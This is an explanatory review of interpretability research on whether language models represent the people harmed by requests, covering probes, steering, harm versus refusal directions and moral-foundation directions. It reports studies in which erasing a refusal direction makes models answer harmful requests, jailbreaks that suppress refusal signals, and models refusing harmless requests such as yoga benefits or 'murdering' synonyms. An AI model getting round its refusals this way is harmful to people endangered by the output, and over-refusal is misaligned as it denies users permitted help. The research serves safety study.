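# Do language models internally represent the people harmed by their outputs?

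## What counts as representing the person who could be harmed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train them first on a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

A language model asked for help poisoning a colleague will usually refuse, and may add that the colleague could die. That remark is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. The model may have computed something about the colleague and the danger to them. It may equally have reacted to the word "poison", to the request's general similarity to other harmful ones, or to a rule learned in training that happens to fit. The cause matters when the wording changes, because a model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse to discuss the poisoning in a detective novel and will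 go along with a blandly worded request that endangers somebody.

Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers a model computes between request and reply. Researchers can use it to test whether those numbers represent the affected person, meaning anyone who would be hurt if the model did what was asked. This may be the user, a named third party outside the conversation, or the members of a group. Most experiments measure something broader, such as harm in general, so it helps to define in advance what would count as representing the affected person.

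### Activations, directions and interventions

Suppose a user wants help with a plan in which Ana poisons Ben. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Qwen3.6-27B, one of three models that Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined in *A Bag of Concepts?*, has 64 layers, and each list holds 5,120 numbers.

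The lists build up by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running total, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is a fixed starting list for the token, a(k) is what layer k's attention step adds by moving information between tokens, and m(k) is what the layer then computes for each token separately. This running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The starting list for "Ben" is the same whether Ben gives the poison or drinks it, so any information about Ben's role has to come later, through attention to the other words.

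A direction is a line through this space of numbers along which some concept appears to vary. To find one for poisoning, a researcher might average the activations for many requests about poisoning, then subtract the average for many requests about cooking. A new request's position along this line then serves as its score for the concept. The idea that concepts lie along straight lines is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

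A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. The researcher trains it on a few thousand labeled requests to separate poisonings from recipes, then tests it on requests outside the training set. Unlike probing, steering changes the activations. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to them while the model is running and observes the output. If adding the poisoning direction while the model processes a request for soup makes it refuse, the direction has some influence on refusal.

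Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a linguist or an actor does the seeing, and that end in a blank for the seer's occupation. They copied one token's activation at one layer from the linguist prompt into the actor prompt. If the answer moved from "actor" towards "linguist", that activation carried the information the answer depended on. In OLMo-2-13B, the token whose activation affected the answer shifted from the subject of the sentence in early layers to the last token in late ones. The same method applied to "Ana poisons Ben" could show where, if anywhere, the identity of the poisoner or the victim affects a refusal.

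One direction in a model's activations tracks the harm signal, meaning whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is easy to confuse with the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Steering along a refusal direction can change whether a model refuses, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal.

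### Five contents, and two sentences with the same words

A model given the request about Ana and Ben might encode any of these:

1. The request is harmful.
2. The harm is of a certain kind, poisoning rather than fraud.
3. The harm has a certain severity, meaning how bad the outcome would be for those affected. Alarming words can describe a mild outcome, and dull words a fatal one.
4. The text mentions a person.
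5. A particular person in the text is the one who gets hurt.

Any of the first four can occur without the fifth. For example, a birthday poem for Ben mentions a person but harms nobody. A request to contaminate a reservoir is severely harmful, even though no person appears in the text.

"Ana poisons Ben" and "Ben poisons Ana" contain the same words and describe the same kind of harm, equally severe and involving the same two people, but the victim is different. If a model represented each sentence only as a sum of concepts, the two representations would be identical, because a sum does not depend on order. According to Zhang and McCoy, telling them apart requires binding, which means combining each filler (here, a person) with a role (poisoner or victim) before adding the results together.

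A two-by-two grid shows the difference between representing who is present and representing who is harmed. The rows stand for Ana and Ben, and the columns for poisoner and victim. "Ana poisons Ben" puts a 1 in Ana's poisoner cell and a 1 in Ben's victim cell, while "Ben poisons Ana" fills the other two cells. Each row adds up to 1 in both grids, so the row totals show that Ana and Ben are present but not which of them is the victim. The victim column shows that. Zhang and McCoy fitted a scheme of this kind to the activations of three language models reading simple subject–verb–object sentences, and it accounted for more than 60% of the variation. Their sentences all followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so it is unclear how well the scheme applies to ordinary requests.

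### A toy calculation

A model's representation that a person is mentioned is the easiest to mistake for a representation of a victim. As an illustration, we can use an imaginary model whose activations have only three numbers and average them for each of four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a person | 4 | 3 | 2 |
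| Harmful, without a person | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, with a person | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless, without a person | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first number tracks harm. It is 4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, whoever is in them. The second tracks the mention of a person, at 3 with one and 1 without. To isolate what neither of these explains, take the first row, subtract the second and the third, and add the fourth:

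(4,3,2) − (4,1,0) − (1,3,0) + (1,1,0) = (0,0,2)

This quantity is the interaction. Adding a person changes the average by (0,2,2) in a harmful request and by (0,2,0) in a harmless one. The difference between these changes is (0,0,2), because the effects of harm and of mentioning a person cancel. The third number is the extra effect of adding a person when the request is harmful, and in this model it is the only component specific to a victim.

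The usual way of finding a harm direction would blur this. Subtracting the average of the two harmless rows from the average of the two harmful ones gives (3,0,1), which is mostly harm with a small victim component. The mixing is worse if the harmful examples all name people and the harmless ones do not, which can easily happen in a collection of test prompts. The subtraction then gives (3,2,2), and a researcher who called this direction "harm" would be measuring three things at once.

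A probe that detects "harmful, and a person is present" may only be combining two separate facts, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents a victim. In the rows above, the first two numbers add up to 7, 5, 4 and 2, and a cut-off at 6 picks out exactly the harmful requests with a person without using the third number.

Even a real interaction may be interference that no later computation uses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* proposed that a model computes each feature slightly differently when another is present because the two share machinery, which could produce such interference. A robust interaction also does not show who the victim is. "Ana poisons Ben" and "Ben poisons Ana" both belong in the top row of the table, along with a poisoning that Ben merely witnesses. An experiment on victims therefore has to swap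 the roles as well as add and remove the people.

Dawlah and colleagues built their test sentences that way, though with harmless verbs. In one set, a doctor treats a lawyer or a lawyer treats a doctor, each in the active and the passive. The model then completes an answer to "Who treated someone?", and the score is the log odds of "doctor" over "lawyer". The score was +8.75 in the active and +8.37 in the passive when the doctor treated the lawyer, and −2.38 and −1.00 when the lawyer treated the doctor. Averaging over word order leaves a gap of about 10.3 that depends on role alone. They measure an intervention by how much it changes this gap, a difference of differences like the one in the toy table.

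### Three tests

Evidence that a model represents a victim, or any of the other four contents, can meet three standards:

1. A probe can read the content out of the activations, on examples outside its training set.
2. The readout survives controls for topic and vocabulary.
3. Changing the content inside the model changes what the model does.

Readout and intervention correspond to information and use, two criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises. Harding also requires that activations be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops that condition and instead requires that what a model represents help to explain its behaviour over a range of tasks. This requirement is sensible for victims, because a representation that Ben is in danger should affect the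 model's answers both when the user asks for the poison and when the user asks who should see a doctor.

Even the readout test needs a baseline, because a readout can learn part of the task by itself. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small models on Wikipedia text, froze their layers, and fitted a simple readout to answer questions about who did what to whom. It scored between 36 and 45 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer. The same readout scored 24 to 26 on models with random layers, so pre-training contributed 12 to 19 points.

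Probes can do worse when controls rule out shortcuts. If every training sentence about a victim were in the passive, for example, a probe could do well by detecting the word "by". Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, guarded against this by testing their classifier on sentence structures absent from its training. In four older models, none trained to follow instructions, the classifier could barely tell whether two sentences assigned the roles (who acted and who was acted on) in the same way. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance is 50%. The information was not entirely missing, since one attention head in BERT, a model from 2018, reached 79%.

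Dawlah and colleagues report much higher accuracy for newer models, between 97.5% and 98.9% when reading role at the end of the sentence, but only for pairs of occupations, such as doctor and nurse, that the probe had already encountered. When they trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy at the same position fell to about 28%, well below chance. They attribute this reversal to the probing setup. Reading at the occupation word instead gave 59% to 64% on new pairs, though in many of the sentences that word comes before the verb, when a model that processes text from left to right has no role to record yet. The near-perfect score therefore passes the readout test, but there is much weaker evidence for a general marker of role that would carry over from doctors to Ben.

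### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose harmful requests score 3 higher than harmless ones on one number and the same on a second, while long requests raise both numbers equally. The first number alone is a noisy guide to harm, because a long harmless request can outscore a short harmful one. Subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length, so the best probe gives the two numbers weights of 1 and −1, even though the second has nothing to do with harm. Steering along the probe's direction therefore changes the irrelevant number too, and the first number moves only about 71% as far as it would if a push of the same size were applied to it alone.

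Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in practice. They worked with one model each from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families and two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. For each they built a continuous range of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. λ sets how much to correct for that variation. When λ is very large, the correction vanishes and only the mean difference is left. Smaller values move the direction closer to the one that best separates the groups, as subtracting length did above. Any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions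 on unrelated sentences equally.

Within the range, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in all six combinations of model and concept. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when the comparison was repeated at ten depths. The best probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

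However, the size of the penalty depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's steering effect. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore also steer it well, but confirming this requires an intervention. Neither concept tested was harm, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to representations of victims.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a wider gap between the features a probe relies on and those that drive the model's output. It examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activations into separate features. The two sets of features overlapped by about 12%. Switching off the shared features flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features weighted heavily only by the probe and 1% for random features.

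Interventions on roles, the content closest to victimhood, have had mixed results. When Dawlah and colleagues steered along a direction for role, two of their three models shifted their answers about who had acted. But the shift did not alter the gap between the two role assignments any more than control pushes did, so the steering had changed the models' answers without changing the binding. Their check on a related edit failed in all three models, so the steering may have been too weak. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) had more success with a different kind of binding. Moving an item's activation across a small region of the space changed which item the model retrieved for a given entity and relation. This makes it hard to argue that interventions can't change bindings in general.

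Interventions can also mislead. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), an edit may leave some of the target information in place or damage other properties that go along with it. Erasing "victim" from the activations might erase "person" as well, and a drop in refusals would then prove little. Patching replaces everything at the chosen position, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out, so it shows where information is but not what it is. If patching the activation at "Ben" turned a refusal into an answer, the cause could be Ben's role as the victim, his name, or the presence of a second person in the sentence.

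## Probes for harm and their relation to refusal

Later work on harm signals builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at each layer and for each token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate direction, and they kept the most effective one.

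When the researchers erased this direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In one example, Gemma 7B with the direction added refused to list three benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

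Adding the direction may have led to that reply by changing how the model represented yoga, or only by pushing the model to refuse, after which it produced a reason to match. Arditi and colleagues' method of building the direction cannot distinguish these explanations. If one number in the activations records harm and another records the coming refusal, then harmful requests that the model refuses average (1,1) and harmless requests that it answers average (0,0). The difference, (1,1), contains both harm and refusal equally.

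Researchers nonetheless often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, according to Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, who set out to test the assumption. (Whether a single direction is enough even for refusal is also in dispute, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) indicates.)

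### Sorting the requests that models misjudge

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that a model answers, (1,0) in the notation above, and harmless requests that it refuses, (0,1). They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. At both positions, the model has processed the complete instruction. But models refused much less often when the template's closing tokens were missing, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

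At each position, they located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the misjudged requests were closer to. A harmful request that the model answered should be closer to the harmful cluster if the activations at that position record harm, and closer to the answered cluster if they record the model's decision.

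| Misjudged request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refused at the end of the prompt. They did not group by harm at any of the other neighbouring positions examined.

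Some of the labels behind this result are doubtful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, report that the labels for the instruction-token analysis came from runs without the template's closing tokens. They repeated those runs on 18 models and found that the models mostly became incoherent rather than compliant. For Llama-3-8B, removing the tokens raised the number of harmful requests counted as accepted from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model had really complied with fell from 88% to 10%. A garbled reply to a harmful request is not a clear case of harm without refusal, so the sorting at the instruction token is weaker evidence than it looks.

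### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

The sorting shows only what researchers can read from the activations, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They took a harmfulness direction from the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. Adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But since both produce refusals, researchers cannot show that they do different things by counting refusals.

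Their reply-inversion test gets around this. The prompt describes what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a word that usually opens a compliant reply, but here it means that the request is harmful. A push towards harm and a push towards refusing should now produce opposite words. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two requests:

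| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the cake example, the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which could mean only that the intervention was too weak to have an effect. The bomb example is more informative because the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger harm signal should do. The harmfulness direction's effect is also hard to explain as just making refusal words more likely, because it led to refusals on ordinary requests but to "Certainly" in this test.

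A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a model that refuses declines to answer. If adding the refusal direction produces "No", that may undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The authors replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make the model output words that mean refusal in context, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that without the instruction to pick one of two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

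The main contrast still holds despite this objection, because the two directions push the answer to opposite words. However, the objection narrows the conclusion, because the test distinguishes harm only from a tendency to open with a negative word. If models also have a deeper representation of declining to help, the test does not show whether that representation is separate from harm.

### How separate harm and refusal are

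Mishra and colleagues tested the separation differently, using 15 models and the full template. Most models refuse the same obviously harmful requests, so a score that tracks harm will also predict refusals, even if it is unrelated to the decision of the model it came from. They therefore compared pairs of models on requests that one model refused and the other answered.

Their measure uses the AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of another. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For models A and B, the measure is

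Π = π(A,B) + π(B,A) − 1

where π(A,B) is the AUROC with which A's harm score picks out the requests that A refused, and π(B,A) is the same for B. Suppose both models give each request the same score. If that score ranks A's refusals above B's 70% of the time, it must rank B's above A's 30% of the time, and Π is 0. If each score perfectly followed its own model's decisions, Π would be 1.

The median was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. For comparison, the figure was 0.45 for the model's probability of opening with a refusal word, which directly reflects the coming decision. At the last prompt token, the link to the decision began 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. This supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two positions without relying on their doubtful labels. Mishra and colleagues note that the test can't detect any part of the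 refusal decision that all models share, because that part would also score 0.

A model's representation of harm can be separate from its representation of refusal and still affect whether it refuses. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They compared its harm direction with the difference in activations between replies that refused and replies that complied, and the cosine similarity did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. When they added the harm direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

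The low cosine and the strong effect are compatible because later computation can turn a signal along one direction into a change along another. In Sarvam-30B this happened gradually, and when Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction only once, its effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Their account of how refusal builds up during generation comes from this one model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, so it may not apply to models that answer directly.

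Other researchers find the signals for harm and refusal less separate. One study of requests that a model carries out through software tools found the two closely aligned. *HARC* (2026) treats them as separable, but reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, suppress both before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong.

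Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the directions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) treat harm and refusal as a single direction and build it as Arditi and colleagues did, which mixes the two as in the (1,1) example. Even so, the direction that best detected harm in their study did not control refusal when they amplified it. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that the best probe for truthfulness was not the best way to steer it. A low cosine or a low Π cannot establish which of these signals refusal depends on, but patching can test this more directly.

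### One harm direction or many

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions may vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which tracks how these directions develop as Olmo 3 7B is trained, likewise finds that they occupy a shared, structured space rather than converging on one line. This matters here because a single harm signal for fraud, weapons and racial abuse would have little room for details such as the kind of victim.

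In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They trained a separate probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, data theft and weapons. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probe directions.

Both results can be true because the answer depends on the point of comparison. For example, if fraud lies at (5,1,0) and weapons at (5,0,1) relative to the average harmless request, the cosine between them is 25/26, or about 0.96, and one direction accounts for 51/52, or about 98%, of their combined squared length. Relative to the midpoint of the two harms, (5,½,½), fraud lies at (0,½,−½) and weapons at (0,−½,½), which are exact opposites. The large component they share makes the first cosine high, but the small difference between them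 is still enough to tell the categories apart.

The part that the probes in Shah and colleagues' study have in common may reflect style rather than harm. The researchers trained each of the 55 probes on only ten harmful prompts and took the harmless examples for all of them from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Any difference in style between Alpaca and the harmful prompts would show up in every probe. Some of the highest-scoring words, such as "Halifax" and "Fairfield" for weapons, support this suspicion. Mean accuracy also fell from 90% on test examples from the same collections to 65% on examples from other sources.

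Their interventions suggest that the signal is spread out. After they removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes still detected the same harms with high accuracy. Removing all 55 directions at five selected layers barely changed the model's behaviour on harmful prompts, with the share of safe responses going from 89% to 91%. That share should have fallen if the model relied on those directions to recognise what to refuse.

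### Vocabulary and harder harmless requests

The usual test of a harm probe compares requests from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions, with requests from Alpaca. The two sets differ in many ways besides harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that a classifier using only prompt length reaches an AUROC of 0.688 on them. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.7 points out of 100, so the probes did not depend on particular words. But the probe for one model, Mistral, beat a length-only baseline by just 2.5 points.

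Better controls use harmful and harmless requests that resemble each other. Bosco and Srinivasan filled sentence templates with pairs of harmful and harmless actions of similar length. A probe limited to surface features scored 0.54 on these, close to chance, while a harm probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 0.99. However, the paired sentences still name different actions, and a probe can learn which actions are labeled harmful. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the hardest category of requests out of the training data, the AUROC on that category was 0.78.

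In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made the harmless examples even harder to distinguish from harmful ones by pairing requests on the same topic. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for an attack, but only the second is harmful. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca requests, then applied them without retraining to 70 such pairs in five models. For comparison, he trained classifiers that used only the words or characters of each request.

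| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC from activations | AUROC from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated harmful and harmless requests | More requests of that sort | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Unrelated harmful and harmless requests | Same-topic pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Same-topic pairs | Other same-topic pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.954–0.955 |

The probes' performance fell much less than the text classifiers' when the pairs got harder, so the activations contain information more general than vocabulary. The probes were still of little use for deciding which requests to block. With cut-offs that caught about 95% of harmful requests in the original data, they blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, 69 of 70 harmless requests scored above the cut-off.

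The last row of the table shows that a probe could make the distinction when trained on the right examples, which Schwarz tested in three of the models. Balani and Panda saw almost no loss in English for the same reason. Their probe scored 0.997 on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and contrasting ones, after training on XSTest requests. A direction that separates AdvBench from Alpaca is a poor measure of what the model has computed about harm. A high score on matched pairs is also only modest evidence that the model has computed much beyond the wording, because a classifier given only the text scores about 0.95 after the same training.

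Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test on Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the instruction-token signal. Latent Guard checks at every layer whether a request lies closer to the harmful or the harmless average. The test set contained 2,248 requests that earlier researchers or Mishra and colleagues had reworded to make harmful ones sound acceptable and harmless ones sound alarming. Latent Guard's median AUROC was 0.62, or 0.65 with 20 times as much training data. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.75 with the larger training set. A linear probe on the activations scored 0.809, but a classifier that used a general-purpose summary of each sentence's meaning reached 0.794 from the same examples.

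The linear probe on activations clearly outperformed the sentence classifier only on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. Its AUROC on these was 0.11 higher, and it was higher in all 15 models. This is some evidence that the activations carry a harm signal that depends more on what the user is asking for than on how respectable the request sounds, though finding it took 2,000 labelled examples of each kind.

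One harmless request in the set asks for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the detector flagged it only at the end of the prompt, matching the refusal. So the instruction-token signal can be independent of refusal and still be triggered by an alarming word.

### Other languages

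A harm signal that depends on English vocabulary should weaken when requests are translated. Balani and Panda trained probes on English requests and tested them on translations into nine languages. On AdvBench and Alpaca, the probes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. Aziz and colleagues had earlier concluded from similar results that models represent harm just as well in languages with little training text, and that weaker refusal in those languages comes from a poorly placed threshold.

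AUROC was lower on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC on each test and the drop between them for six of the languages.

| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 |
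| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 |

Bad translation does not fully explain the losses. When Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English, the Telugu and Vietnamese versions matched the originals almost equally well, yet the loss in Telugu was about eleven times as large. Another possible cause is that the model splits words in some languages into many more tokens, which may weaken the signal by spreading it out. This accounted for roughly half of the effect, though Hindi has about as many tokens per word as Amharic and lost far less. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern.

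Kompella and Mahajan are more optimistic about Indian languages. Even though they built their harm directions from harmful requests and matched harmless ones, the directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.90 in the middle layers of Sarvam-30B. The two studies can be reconciled. Sarvam-30B's developers built it for these languages, so it may represent them better than Qwen does. A high cosine also shows only that the directions line up, and the signal was weaker outside English, where probes were about 7 percentage points less accurate. The model complied with some harmful requests despite the shared signal, so detecting harm in a language was not enough to make it refuse.

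### What the labels leave out

All of these experiments label requests as harmful or harmless, without recording who would be hurt. "Ana poisons Ben" and "Ben poisons Ana" both count as harmful, so a probe can score perfectly without any information about which of them is the victim. The reply-inversion test has the same limit, since its question is only whether a request could cause harm, not who would be harmed. Its steering results show that a signal for harm in general, the first of the five contents a model might encode, can change the model's answer.

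Finding different directions for different kinds of harm does not show that a model represents the people harmed. Requests about employment scams tend to involve job seekers, and requests about data theft tend to involve companies and their customers, but the requests also differ in topic and vocabulary, and any of these differences could produce separate directions. Schwarz's same-topic pairs remove much of the difference in topic, but the harmful and harmless requests in each pair ask for different actions, and he did not vary the person affected while keeping the action the same.

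The false alarms are another reason not to conclude that the harm signal represents a victim. A writer who "murders" a synonym hurts nobody. Qwen3-8B also declined a request for a plan to "assassinate" procrastination, then offered a plan to overcome it. Latent Guard's score at the end of the prompt flagged that request too.

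## What the decision to refuse draws on

A language model can hold information that has no effect on whether it refuses. When asked directly, it may answer that poisoning Ben would kill him and that killing him would be wrong, yet its refusal to help poison him may depend only on a general harm signal. To find out whether refusal uses more than that signal, researchers have to locate what the model encodes about right and wrong, then check whether changing that encoding changes refusals.

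### Directions for care and harm

Two studies from 2026 used Moral Foundations Theory to look for moral content. In this psychological theory, people judge right and wrong by several partly separate concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, added later, liberty. Care, often written care/harm, covers kindness, cruelty and the suffering of others, so it is the foundation most directly about the person affected.

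In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To get 242 one-sentence scenarios for the moral foundation of care, they took some from a published set, had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style and asked experts to check them. Their care direction is the average activation for these scenarios minus the average for comparison scenarios, such as ones in which somebody breaks a social convention. They then used the directions for care and the other foundations to score Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, each direction gave higher scores to posts about the matching foundation, but the separation was weak. The best of these models averaged an AUROC of only 0.66 at its most favourable layers.

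*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used matched sentences instead. For each of six moral foundations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote moral sentences and paired each with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe trained on 32 of these pairs learned to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones, and its weights gave the direction. In OLMo-2 1B, the probes classified the remaining sentences almost perfectly, though there were only 16 per foundation.

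The care direction was distinct from the other moral directions but not independent of them. At a middle layer, its cosine similarity with them ranged from 0.19 for authority to 0.26 for fairness. Six probes built the same way for non-moral contrasts, such as tense and topic, had an average similarity of only 0.013 with each other. The moral directions therefore share something that does not come merely from comparing marked sentences with neutral ones. They may share emotional tone, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would rule this out. Yu and colleagues, who measured distance differently, also found care somewhat separate in most of their models, while fairness, loyalty and authority were close together.

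A direction for care is not the same as a direction for victims. A sentence about cruelty contains a cruel act, somebody who suffers and an unpleasant tone. If its neutral partner lacks all three, the direction mixes them, much as the toy calculation mixed harm with the presence of a person. The direction also depends heavily on the sentences used to compute it. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.19 between a care direction from the matched pairs and one from five published scenarios. An average over five scenarios is noisy, but this is too little agreement to treat "the care direction" as a single known object.

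Steering shows that the directions can affect what a model says about morality. Yu and colleagues steered models along them while the models filled in a standard questionnaire about moral values. Steering along a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation, and steering the opposite way lowered it. The change was roughly proportional to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Their choice of layer inflated that count slightly, since they picked the layer with the steepest response from those where the response was close to linear. One of the two exceptions was the care foundation in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

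They did not measure refusal, so they do not show whether a model that agrees more strongly that compassion is important also becomes more reluctant to help with a poisoning. Reblitz-Richardson also removed and added foundation directions and saw changes in the model's text, but did not test random directions for comparison and describes these checks as preliminary.

### When moral content and refusal take shape

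Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied refusal itself in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote the study of six foundations, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Yu and Yi's team is separate.

The main experiments use OLMo-3-7B because its developer, Ai2, publishes copies of the model from many stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted average activations for neutral sentences from averages for moral ones in three collections of everyday stories, fables, and commonsense judgments. In one illustrative pair, the moral sentence describes a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral one describes the driver waiting at a traffic light. Each collection gives one direction, and the three directions span a moral subspace. This subspace covers good deeds as well as bad ones, and a greedy dog in a fable as well as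 an injured cyclist, so it is much broader than knowledge about people getting hurt.

The subspace forms early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity with the fully pretrained version was already 0.869, and by the end it had reached 0.999. Fine-tuning on example replies then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine similarity to 0.757, where it stayed through the later stages of training.

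The refusal direction mostly appears after pretraining. In the pretrained model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. That is above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070, but it did not grow during pretraining. The paper compares this with 0.999 for moral content, which is not a fair comparison because the higher figure describes change within pretraining. From the pretrained model to the finished one, the moral subspace kept a cosine of 0.757, so the gap is smaller than the paper presents but still large.

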